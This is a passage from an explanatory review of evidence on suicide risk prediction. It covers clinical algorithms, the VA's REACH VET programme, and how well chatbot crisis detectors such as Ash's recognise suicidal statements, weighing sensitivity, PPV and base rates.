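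To show what such algorithms could do in practice, Spittal and colleagues took a hypothetical one with an LR+ of 10, slightly better than any of their pooled results, and applied it to different groups over one year:

- In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, the PPV for suicide is 0.1%.
- Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, it is 17%.
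- In the same group, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and the PPV for that outcome is 66%.

The 66% is for repeated self-harm, not suicide, in a group that any clinician would already recognise as high risk. It also covers a whole year, and the PPV is lower over shorter periods. For self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, even an algorithm with an LR+ of 20 would have a PPV of 58% over a year but only 30% over four weeks.

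Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than traditional risk scales, and too inaccurate either to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. The comparison with traditional scales is debatable, because the algorithms' LR+ for suicide is 9.9, well above the 2.7 from Large and colleagues' meta-analysis. Much of the difference comes from the threshold, since many machine-learning studies flag only the top 5% of patients, and a stricter threshold raises the LR+ of almost any test. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the older methods would reach an LR+ of about 5 at 95% specificity, about half the algorithms' figure. But the uncertainty interval around 9.9 runs from 3.8 to 21.9, so the algorithms might be no better than the older methods.

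Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias, which makes it harder to tell how accurate the predictions were. More elaborate modelling doesn't seem to help, at least with health records. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) found in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* that it did not improve suicide prediction.

### The case for prediction

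Defenders of prediction accept most of these numbers. In the review *Suicide prediction models* (2019), the psychiatric epidemiologist Ronald Kessler and colleagues respond to critics who say existing tools have no clinical value, but concede that the tools are "suboptimal".

Part of the case for using risk scores is that risk is highly concentrated. Simon and colleagues (2018), whose study is in Spittal's review, scored visits to mental health specialists for suicide risk. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides and 43% of the attempts in the next 90 days. A suicide followed only about 0.3% of these visits, but a health service that could help one patient in twenty would reach far more of those at risk by using the scores than by choosing at random.

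Sometimes a single fact in the record is enough to identify a high-risk group without machine learning. According to Kessler and colleagues' *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020), about 1% of patients in the US veterans' health system enter hospital for psychiatric care each year, and they account for nearly 12% of its suicides over the following 12 months. An algorithm is useful only if it adds to what clinicians can already see.

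Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics judge the tools by the wrong measures. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all require a threshold, but a model can work without one by giving each patient a probability, as heart disease calculators do. The clinician and patient can then decide what to do with it. Their example is OxSATS, which uses 11 routine items to estimate the chance of suicide in the year after self-harm. Its developers used data from more than 37,000 people in Sweden. In external validation, which tests a model on people whose data were not used to build it, OxSATS had an AUC of 0.77. The most promising models for predicting death and other bad outcomes in hospital patients with COVID-19 had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.79, so suicide models are not unusually poor by medical standards.

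Probabilities are useful only if they are accurate, a property called calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 2% risk, about 20 of them will die by suicide. OxSATS was reasonably well calibrated in its external test. Many older scales produce no probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. But as with the rescaled scores discussed earlier, good calibration doesn't make a model any better at distinguishing patients who will die by suicide from those who won't.

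### When is a false alarm worth it?

Net-benefit analysis puts a number on the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. It asks how many unneeded interventions a clinician would accept in order to reach one person who needs help. *When impact trials are not feasible* explains the method with kidney disease. A doctor might prefer five patients to have preparatory surgery for dialysis too early than one patient to have it too late. Each false positive then counts one-fifth as much as a true positive:

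net benefit = true positives − (false positives ÷ number accepted)

The researchers then compare the model with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating nobody. Treating nobody always scores zero.

The veterans' model from Kessler and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how the answer can change. Spittal and colleagues list its sensitivity as 22.4% and its specificity as 94.9%, with about 0.3% of patients dying by suicide in the year after discharge. For every 100,000 discharges, there would be 300 suicides. The model would flag 67 of those patients, along with about 5,085 others. Its net benefit, and that of treating everyone, would be:

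| Unneeded interventions accepted per person reached | Use the model | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | −200 | −4,947 |
| 99 | +16 | −707 |
| 499 | +57 | +100 |

If the intervention is so burdensome or intrusive that a clinician would accept only 19 unneeded interventions for each needed one, treating nobody is better than using this model. At 99, using the model is better than treating nobody or treating everyone. At 499, which might suit a friendly phone call, treating everyone is best. The model is the best option only between about 75 and 400. These results are for a threshold fixed at roughly the top 5% of patients. A full analysis would adjust the threshold to the clinician's preference, so the model could do somewhat better than the table suggests.

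*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* found a similar pattern when it tested a model on people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. For clinicians willing to act on a risk below 0.06%, the model was no better than screening everyone. It was useful only at higher thresholds.

Intensive support after discharge probably belongs in the middle of this range. In *Evaluation of a Model to Target High-risk Psychiatric Inpatients*, Kessler, Bauer and colleagues describe it as potentially effective at preventing suicide but likely to be cost-effective only for high-risk patients. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an analysis of US primary care by Ross and colleagues (2021) that estimated the PPV needed for an intervention to be cost-effective, assuming a specificity of 95%. For safety planning with follow-up phone calls, the required PPV was only 0.8% for suicide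 attempts and 0.07% for deaths. For cognitive behavioural therapy, it was 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths.

These requirements are strikingly low, but both kinds of analysis assume that the intervention works for the people the model finds. Testing that assumption requires running a programme.

### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run such a programme, REACH VET, since 2017. Government Executive (2025) calls it the department's earliest and most ambitious initiative to direct support to the veterans at highest risk. Every month, a model with 61 variables scores all patients in the veterans' health system and flags the top 0.1%, about 6,000 people. A coordinator at each site then alerts their clinicians, who review the patients' treatment, contact them and offer more care, such as a safety plan, where it seems useful.

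Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, recalculated REACH VET scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model scored 6.28 million patients, of whom 179 died by suicide within 30 days. It flagged 6,276 patients, of whom between three and four died by suicide. The flagged patients' suicide rate was 19 times that of everyone else, but the PPV was 0.054%, and 98.1% of the deaths were among patients the model had not flagged. Preventing every suicide in the flagged group would have reduced the monthly total by only about 2%.

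The PPV is low partly because the programme produced more than 6,000 flags and there were only 179 suicides, so even a perfect model could have reached only about 2.8%. The missed deaths are more troubling, because a perfect model could have flagged all 179. For suicide attempts and deaths combined, the same flags had a much higher PPV of 5.2%, but 85.5% of these events still occurred outside the flagged group.

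An inaccurate model can still be part of a useful programme. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, tested whether REACH VET helped the patients it flagged. They could not simply compare patients before and after the flag, because people tend to enter the top 0.1% of predicted risk at a particularly bad time and many would improve without help.

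They therefore applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find patients it would have flagged. Among patients flagged once the programme was running, the share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before the flag to the six months after. Among the earlier patients, it fell by 7 points without the programme, so most of the apparent improvement would probably have happened anyway.

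McCarthy and colleagues also subtracted the changes in patients just below the cut-off, to account for other differences between the two periods. This left a reduction of 2 percentage points in documented attempts, or 5 points after adjustment for age and sex. The direction is encouraging, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate more than doubled after such a simple adjustment. The evaluation also relied on attempts recorded by the health system. If clinicians paid closer attention to flagged patients, they may have recorded a larger share of those patients' attempts, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

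Patients in the programme also completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. Among those with no recent safety plan, the chance of getting a new one rose by about 8 percentage points after adjustment. But the study found no effect on deaths from suicide or any other cause within six months.

A longer follow-up had the same result. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, used 266,246 observations and followed patients for up to two years. They estimated that suicide risk with the programme was 18% higher after six months, 25% higher after one year and 8% lower after two years. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the two-year data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in risk to a 24% increase.

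Dent and colleagues could have missed a reduction in deaths, since they calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% change in suicide risk over a year. They also suggest that the programme may help some groups more than others. People who die by suicide tend to be older and are more often men than those who survive an attempt, so a programme could reduce attempts without having much effect on deaths. So far, there is fairly good evidence that REACH VET increases contact with care, weaker evidence that it reduces attempts and no evidence that it reduces deaths.

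REACH VET also shows how the choice of predictors can leave people out. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) describes a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a newsroom, which found that the model gave extra weight to men who were divorced or widowed but to no group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. Researchers have since developed a second version, REACH VET 2.0. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it uses 650 predictors and data from more than seven million veterans.

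### Two standards of usefulness

Critics and defenders agree that most people flagged as high-risk will not die by suicide, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that any suicide model will have a low PPV. The two sides disagree on a narrower factual question, whether the new algorithms improve on the old scales. Spittal and colleagues think they do not, while Seyedsalehi and Fazel think the best recent models are a real advance, especially in calibration. Better validation studies could settle this question. Researchers are still developing new models. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* (Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents one for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders.

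The larger disagreement is about what a prediction has to achieve. Spittal and colleagues treat the algorithms as screening tests and compare them with 12 accepted principles for screening programmes. The algorithms partly meet one principle and fully meet only one other, which is that researchers understand how common the condition is and whom it affects. By this standard, a PPV of 0.1% in the general population is far too low. Yet it is above the 0.07% threshold at which Ross and colleagues calculated that safety planning and phone calls become cost-effective. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and populations, but it shows how the choice of standard can determine whether a given PPV is high enough.

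Nielssen and colleagues object to reserving help for people with high risk scores. They argue that the many false positives make harmful or restrictive interventions hard to justify, and that there is no good reason to deny effective, harmless ones to lower-risk patients, who are still far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. They would give every patient an adequate standard of care as a "universal precaution". British clinical guidelines also reject using risk scores to decide who gets treatment.

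This argument is persuasive for any intervention cheap enough to give everyone. It is weaker for intensive case management or a long course of therapy, because a health service without enough places has to choose who gets them. If it doesn't use a risk score, it has to rely on waiting lists and clinical judgement, and clinical judgement has been no better than scores at predicting suicide.

Defenders also have to account for what happens to people below the threshold. Net-benefit analysis counts a missed case as zero, the same as having no model. That is right only if the people the model misses keep the care they would have received anyway. If a clinician cancels a follow-up appointment because of a low score, the model has made that patient worse off. Teismann and colleagues warn that services typically do little to prevent suicide in patients they have labelled low-risk. REACH VET reduces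 this danger by keeping usual care for everyone and adding care for flagged patients.

Randomised trials would be the best way to find out whether acting on predictions helps. Seyedsalehi and Fazel wrote in 2024 that they knew of no such study for any suicide prediction model. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes one in the behavioural health clinics of three large US health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, all sites adopt the new method in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. At least one of the systems, Kaiser Permanente Northwest, already gives every patient a questionnaire at outpatient behavioural health visits, so the trial can show what a prediction model adds to asking everyone. The trial will probably provide more evidence about attempts than about deaths, because Kaiser's clinics see about 50,000 patients a year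 and those of Henry Ford Health, another of the three, more than 60,000, far short of the 1.4 million that Dent and colleagues would have needed to detect a 10% change in suicides.

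## Does the clinical record apply to chatbots?

In the clinical studies, researchers tried to forecast who would later harm themselves or die by suicide. A chatbot's crisis classifier is usually meant to recognise that someone is writing about suicide now. The poor record of forecasting therefore does not prove that classifiers will fail at recognition, but it does limit what a company can conclude from a correct flag about what the user will later do.

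### Recognising is easier than forecasting

Recognition is easier than forecasting partly because the evidence is already in the text, whereas a forecast also depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as a quarrel, a job offer or a visit from a friend.

People also express suicidal thoughts far more often than they die by suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent each week. Teismann and colleagues quote a US suicide rate of 13 per 100,000 people a year, or roughly one in 400,000 a week. If ChatGPT users died by suicide at that rate, these signs would be about 600 times as common as deaths.

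With a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 90, about 12% of the earlier classifier's flags would be correct if the target were explicit signs of planning or intent. If the target were death within the week and the LR+ stayed the same, about one flag in 4,400 would be correct. But its LR+ would be lower for that target. The best clinical algorithms reached an LR+ of about 10 for suicide, which would mean one correct flag in 40,000.

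*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the helpline Crisis Text Line, distinguishes between labelling a finished text and monitoring a live conversation. Machine-learning models have shown some skill at labelling finished texts, such as social media posts and clinical notes. Monitoring a live chat is harder because the classifier has to assess risk before the conversation is over, and the relevant remarks may be weeks apart.

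Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from even a complete transcript. Two people may write nearly the same words while one is agitated and the other calm, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. When a classifier is right about what someone wrote, its operator can still be wrong about how that person feels, and even more wrong about what they will do.

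### After a correct detection

A study of more than 80,000 people, which Teismann and colleagues use as an illustration, gives some idea of how well a true report of suicidal thoughts predicts suicide. Patients answered a PHQ-9 question about how often they had had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Those who answered "nearly every day" resemble the people a perfect detector would flag, because all of them had reported frequent thoughts of this kind. Only about one in 300 of them died by suicide within a year of answering, though that was ten times the rate among those who answered "not at all".

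The tenfold difference is uncertain because the study recorded only 46 suicides. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon et al., 2016) repeated the analysis in four health systems with 509,945 outpatients, 484 of whom died by suicide. Over two years, the risk of suicide was 0.04% after an answer of "not at all" and 0.19% after "nearly every day", a fivefold difference. For any suicide attempt, fatal or not, the risk rose from 0.5% to 3.5%. The researchers compare a risk of about 3% to the risk of stroke in outpatients with an irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure, so it is high enough to justify treatment.

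The risk is much lower over a single week. Among patients with near-daily suicidal thoughts, about one in 500 attempted suicide within seven days and about one in 10,000 died. Simon and colleagues conclude that short-term prediction "is not feasible" and that clinicians put too much emphasis on it. They describe the thoughts as a sign of lasting vulnerability. Patients who reported them nearly every day had about ten times the usual risk of an attempt at first, and still about four times after 18 months.

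These small individual risks would still add up across a chatbot's users. Suppose that all of the 1.35 million people a week implied by OpenAI's estimate were real cases, with the same risk as the patients who had near-daily thoughts. About 2,700 would attempt suicide within the week, and about 135 would die. A company would have good reason to respond to all 1.35 million, but it could not tell from the flag alone which of them would die.

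The true numbers could be higher or lower. Clinicians usually saw the patients' answers and probably acted on them, whereas many chatbot users have no clinician. But most of the questionnaires came from people with a recent mental health diagnosis or treatment, who may have been more unwell than the average chatbot user. OpenAI's category is also narrower than the PHQ-9 question, which includes passive thoughts of being better off dead.

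More explicit statements carry more risk. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used interview and questionnaire, grades suicidal ideation from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan). Daray, Grendas and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts*, pooled studies of the scale and found that each extra point multiplied the odds of a later non-fatal attempt by 1.46. If every point has the same effect, a person at the top of the scale has about 4.5 times the odds of a person at the bottom. This supports responding more strongly to a stated plan than to a passing wish, but it improves forecasting only modestly. Only two of the studies linked severity to deaths, which was too few to pool.

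### Most people who die had not told the assessor

A detector can also miss people who give no sign of risk. In the study by Simon and colleagues, patients who had answered "not at all" accounted for 36% of the suicides and 39% of the attempts within 30 days of a questionnaire.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 71 studies with 4.7 million people, reports a higher share. About 60% of the 5,811 people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. The results differed between psychiatric patients and other participants, who included primary care patients, soldiers, prisoners and the general population. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published figures.

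| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 46% | 81% | 2.4 | 3.9% |
| Non-psychiatric | 22% | 96% | 5.5 | 0.3% |

General-purpose chatbots have more in common with the second row. Outside psychiatry, expressed suicidal thoughts were more strongly associated with later suicide, but nearly four in five of the people who died by suicide had not expressed any. The positive predictive value (PPV) was lower because suicide was rarer. McHugh and colleagues urge caution about all of these averages because they could not explain most of the enormous variation between studies.

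People who deny suicidal thoughts and later attempt suicide may have answered truthfully. The average follow-up in the cohort studies was about nine years, and many people may have become suicidal long after the assessment. Some attempts also come with almost no warning, even to the person who makes them. Teismann and colleagues cite surveys in which 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

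Concealment is common too. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, found that only 46% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. Disclosure was less common among people who died by suicide than in community samples. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, a study of Swedish medical records, reports that about 90% of the young people who died by suicide had seen a health service in the previous two years, but only about 30% had any suicidal communication in their notes, and 13% had mentioned a plan.

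Other surveys suggest that people are more open than this. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,074 people who had ever had suicidal thoughts, and 76% said they had told someone. The answer seems to depend heavily on who takes part. Surveys can't include people who have died by suicide, and people willing to tell a researcher about suicidal thoughts may also be more willing to tell a friend. Telling one person at some point in a lifetime is also a much lower standard than telling the right person during a crisis.

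A chatbot user's failure to mention suicidal thoughts is even weaker evidence of safety than a patient's denial in a clinic. The patient who ticks "not at all" has answered a question about such thoughts, while a user asking for a recipe was never asked. A company that treats unflagged users as safe would be making a stronger assumption than the clinicians who mislabelled patients as low-risk.

### Thoughts that pass in an afternoon

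Questionnaires about the past two weeks blur changes that happen within a day. To see those changes, researchers send people short questions on their phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment.

*Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Over 42 days, they answered some questions hours apart and others every ten minutes for an hour, giving 20,255 observations. They rated their desire to die and their intent to act at that moment from zero to ten (Harvard Gazette, *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought*, 2023).

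A statistical model's estimate of the average period of severe suicidal desire fell from 9.5 hours with questions hours apart to 1.4 hours with questions ten minutes apart. Widely spaced questions can miss a dip between two high ratings, so two short episodes look like one long one. Periods of raised suicidal intent were shorter than periods of raised desire.

Teenagers' suicidal thoughts fluctuate too, though seldom from one extreme to the other. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) questioned 51 psychiatric inpatients aged 12 to 18 seven times a day for a week. Differences within the same person accounted for 42% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between people for the rest. On a scale from 4 to 20, the rating moved by more than four points between consecutive answers about 14% of the time, and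 by more than eight points only 2%. Some teenagers' ratings hardly changed all week. The study excluded patients at acute risk, so it may have missed the sharpest swings.

Suicidal thoughts can fade within two hours while the risk stays high for 18 months. These findings are compatible if a vulnerable person has many short episodes. In that case, a flag may be out of date by the evening as a sign of acute distress but remain valid for a year or more as a sign that the user has such episodes.

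So if the person who lost their job sends a calm message about the household budget an hour later, they may still be in danger.

### What a chatbot hears and what it doesn't know

Some weaknesses of clinical assessment come from its setting, and a chatbot doesn't share them. For example, a clinician can assess only people who come for care. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* cites a UK inquiry that finds each year that about 73% of people who die by suicide had no contact with mental health services in the year before they died. Many people in that position may use a chatbot every day.

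Users may also tell a chatbot more than they tell other people. NPR describes such a case in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, mostly about everyday matters such as recipes and job applications. She had also told ChatGPT plainly that she was having suicidal thoughts.

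ChatGPT did detect the suicidal thoughts on that occasion. Its reply acknowledged them, suggested professional help and a safety plan, and gave a crisis line number. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the record for NPR, said she would have talked about the thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they came. She also thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist.

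One case can't show how many people confide only in a chatbot. The disclosure meta-analysis offers some indirect support for the idea that some people do, since people disclosed more often in writing online than in speech. But in a UK survey of suicidal patients, *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, 88% of those who had used the internet in connection with suicide had told someone about their thoughts, compared with 73% of those who had not. Those who went online also had more frequent and more intense suicidal thoughts, which may be why more of them had told someone. Many chatbot users may therefore also confide in other people.

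Frequent contact might eventually improve forecasting as well. *A pilot study using frequent inpatient assessments of suicidal thinking*, by Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, starts from the idea that repeated smartphone questions may reveal more about short-term risk than a single assessment. A chatbot could have months of messages from the same person, but these would be harder to use than the ratings in such a study because users choose when and what to write. A week without dark remarks could mean that someone is better, busy or too unwell to write.

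A chatbot's clearest advantage is speed. If severe suicidal desire lasts an hour or two, it will pass before an appointment the following week, but a chatbot can reply within seconds. The teenagers in the German study also tended to have stronger suicidal thoughts in the evening, when outpatient clinics are usually closed, than in the morning.

Against this, a chatbot company is missing much of what a clinician would look up or ask about:

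- **History.** In Daray and colleagues' meta-analysis, past suicidal behaviour tripled the odds of a later attempt. A medical record may show it, but a chatbot knows only if the user brings it up.
- **Identity.** The company sees an account. It may not know the user's age, where they are tonight or whether two members of a household share the login.
- **Outcomes.** The PHQ-9 researchers could link answers to hospital records and death certificates. A chatbot company usually has neither.
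- **Context.** A clinician seldom has to wonder whether the patient across the desk is a fictional character. In a chat, the novelist's chapter can look like a confession, and some people in real distress present their own thoughts as fiction.

A chatbot can make up for part of this by asking whether a story is about the user, whether they have felt this way before and whether someone is with them. The answers may be untrue, as they may be in a clinic, but they would turn a guess based on a stray remark into something closer to an assessment.

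### Clinicians disagree about the right answer

A developer needs correctly labeled conversations to train or test a classifier. For forecasting, the label is a matter of fact, namely whether the person died by suicide. Detection is an easier task, but its labels are less certain because they are someone's opinion.

In a review published by OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health situations, including conversations about suicide. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. The review measured agreement about the quality of replies, not about whether a user was suicidal. Clinicians might agree more on the latter, because recognising a problem is often easier than choosing the best response to it.

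Agreement of this kind puts a ceiling on any measured score. Suppose each reply really is either desirable or undesirable, and each expert judges it correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For agreement of 71% to 77%, *a* is 82% to 87%, so an automated grader that was always right would match a single expert's labels only that often. A developer can raise this limit by having several experts label each example and using the majority label, but this doesn't help where the experts make the same mistakes or where there is no right answer.

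Evidence on agreement about risk itself is less encouraging. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment* describes a recent experiment in which psychotherapists and psychology students sorted written case descriptions into risk categories. Agreement was low in both groups, and therapists who rated the same case twice were only moderately consistent. Ratings of "low" and "high" risk matched more often than ratings of "moderate" risk.

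Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots also do best when risk is obviously low or high and struggle with cases in between. Some of their apparent errors on these intermediate cases may be real, while others may be disagreements with a label that a second clinician would also have disputed. Researchers who report a single accuracy figure for intermediate cases should also report how often the clinicians agreed.

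Label errors distort measured performance the most when cases are rare. If clinicians read the conversations of a million users, 1,500 of whom were real cases, and found every case but mislabeled one non-case in 1,000, they would label about 2,500 users as cases, roughly 1,000 of them in error. A perfect classifier would flag only the 1,500 real cases, so its sensitivity would appear to be 60% when measured against these labels.

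### Which findings carry over?

Base-rate arithmetic applies to chatbots because it holds for any test. The accuracy figures from clinics, such as an LR+ of 3 or 10, measure how well clinicians, scales and algorithms have forecast suicide, so they don't apply to detection. A program can be much better at recognising an explicit suicidal statement than these methods have been at forecasting suicide. Critics who cite the clinical figures as proof that chatbots can't detect suicidal talk are using evidence about forecasting.

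The same figures are relevant once a company treats a flag as a forecast, for instance if it ranks users by their chance of dying or calls an ambulance because of a score. Chatbots have more frequent contact with people than clinics do but less background information, and there is no evidence yet that they predict suicide better. They might, particularly over hours or days, where clinics have almost no data.

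The suicide risk of correctly flagged chatbot users is unknown. The nearest substitute is the PHQ-9 results, which come from American outpatients who answered a standard question, usually with a clinician ready to respond. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see how the conversations affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help.

Morrin and colleagues propose testing this by linking transcripts that users consent to donate to later hospital admissions, self-harm and other health outcomes, under strict privacy controls. At the rates Simon and colleagues found among patients with near-daily thoughts, the study would need about 50,000 correctly flagged volunteers to observe 100 suicide attempts within a week, and about a million to observe 100 deaths.

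## How accurate are chatbot detectors in tests and in use?

Checking a forecast of suicide takes years, but clinicians can check whether a program recognises suicidal statements by reading a sample of conversations. The audit of the mental health chatbot Ash is probably the most informative public example because it used a random sample of real conversations. Most other tests use conversations that researchers wrote, simulated or picked.

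### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* covers 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025. The researchers sampled users who had agreed to share their data for research and kept only conversations with at least three messages. They looked for suicidal thoughts or for self-harm without suicidal intent.

Ash has two safeguards that run during a conversation. The chatbot's own model can give crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can trigger a banner. For the audit, the researchers added a "judge", a language model that read each finished conversation four times. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

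| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also flagged by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
| Real cases among those reviewed | 45 | 35 |
| Real cases with no crisis resources from Ash | 3 | 0 |

In September, 84% of the conversations that reached the clinicians were false alarms. Under the stricter December rule, which the researchers adopted to reduce the clinicians' workload, 49% were false alarms, and the clinicians had a quarter as many conversations to read. They also confirmed fewer real cases, although some of that drop may reflect differences between the two months.

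These counts do not give the judge's sensitivity, because the clinicians saw only conversations it had flagged. For that, the researchers used the blinded review of 600 random conversations. At the December threshold, the judge's results were:

| | Real case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| No flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The judge detected all six real cases and raised five false alarms, for a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 54.5%. That is a good result at a base rate of 1%. The positive likelihood ratio (LR+) was about 119, somewhat better than the 90 of the hypothetical classifier in earlier examples.

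However, the sensitivity estimate is based on only six cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge could miss nearly half of all real cases. The PPV is based on 11 flags, and the same method gives it an interval of 23% to 83%.

### The banner is a different program

The 54.5% figure is for the judge, whose output Ash's users never see. The audit includes less information about the live classifier that triggers the banner, and that information is less favorable.

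Clinicians confirmed 80 real cases that the live classifier had missed. The classifier and the judge both flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught only 85% of the real cases that the judge flagged. The random sample suggests a lower figure. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations were real cases, there were about 200, and a classifier that missed 80 of them caught about 60%. This estimate depends on only six cases, so it could be far off.

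The PPV of the banner is unknown because the audit did not send the classifier's own flags to clinicians. Some banners are also meant to appear when nobody is in danger. For example, Ash's designers let the classifier respond to a mention of past suicidal thoughts while the chatbot continues the conversation.

In 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed, the chatbot's reply included crisis resources. The chatbot can connect an indirect remark with something the user explained earlier, which the classifier failed to do in at least one conversation.

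The other three cases involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the chatbot calmed the user down but gave no helpline, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. The researchers still counted this as a failure. That is the right choice for an audit with a fixed standard, but a chatbot that gives no helpline number may still have responded to the crisis.

Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. Outsiders cannot repeat the review because the transcripts are private. The clinicians did not see the programs' results, which reduces bias in the sample of 600, but the company still chose the definitions and the threshold. Users who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who refuse.

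### From Ash to ChatGPT

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but the base rate fell from 1% to the 0.15% that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, Bayes' rule implies that its PPV would fall from 54.5% to about 15%. The PPV would be 4% at the least favourable ends of the two confidence intervals and 33% at the most favourable ends.

This calculation isolates the effect of the base rate. It does not predict how the judge would perform on ChatGPT, for several reasons.

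The 1% base rate is a share of conversations and includes self-harm and passing suicidal thoughts, whereas OpenAI's is measured per user and covers a narrower range of cases.

The judge might also have a higher specificity on ChatGPT, where fewer ordinary conversations touch on despair. If this cut the judge's false positive rate to a tenth, the PPV at a base rate of 0.15% would be 64% instead of 15%. But ChatGPT probably also has more novelists and students writing about suicide, which could raise the false positive rate.

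The judge's task was also easier than a live detector's, because it read each conversation four times, after the conversation had ended. A detector that decides whether to show a banner has to work with an unfinished conversation, at a cost the company will accept for every user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), ChatGPT has more than one billion users a week.

### Five prompts for the same model

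A detector can easily achieve perfect sensitivity if it is allowed more false alarms. In one experiment, five clinical experts labelled each of 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot for suicide or crisis risk. The researchers then gave a single language model five prompts, each with instructions to be more sensitive than the one before, and did no extra training.

With the least sensitive prompt, the model missed 87% of the real cases. It missed about 1% with the fourth prompt and none with the fifth, but false alarms rose with each increase in sensitivity. The model took less than a second on average, so a company could run such a check on every message.

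A claim of 100% sensitivity is therefore of little use without the false positive rate. The fourth prompt's sensitivity of 98.9% would result from one miss among about 90 cases, so real cases probably made up close to half of the 200 segments. With so few cases, a detector that caught all of them could still miss around 3% of cases in the long run.

The model tended to make errors on segments where the clinicians disagreed. The researchers interpret these errors as unavoidable uncertainty rather than failures of the model. That is plausible, but a longer conversation or one direct question might have settled some of these cases.

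### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

Many public tests grade the chatbot model's replies to a user in distress without examining the company's classifier. They treat a suitable reply as evidence that the model recognised the problem.

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is one of these. For the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, researchers at the mental health company Spring Health generated 90 conversations between chatbots and ten simulated users. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human care.

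The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When a language model used the same scoring guide, its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. This is good evidence that the automated grader can replace clinicians in scoring these conversations, but weaker evidence about real users, because the clinicians had mixed opinions of how realistic the simulated users were.

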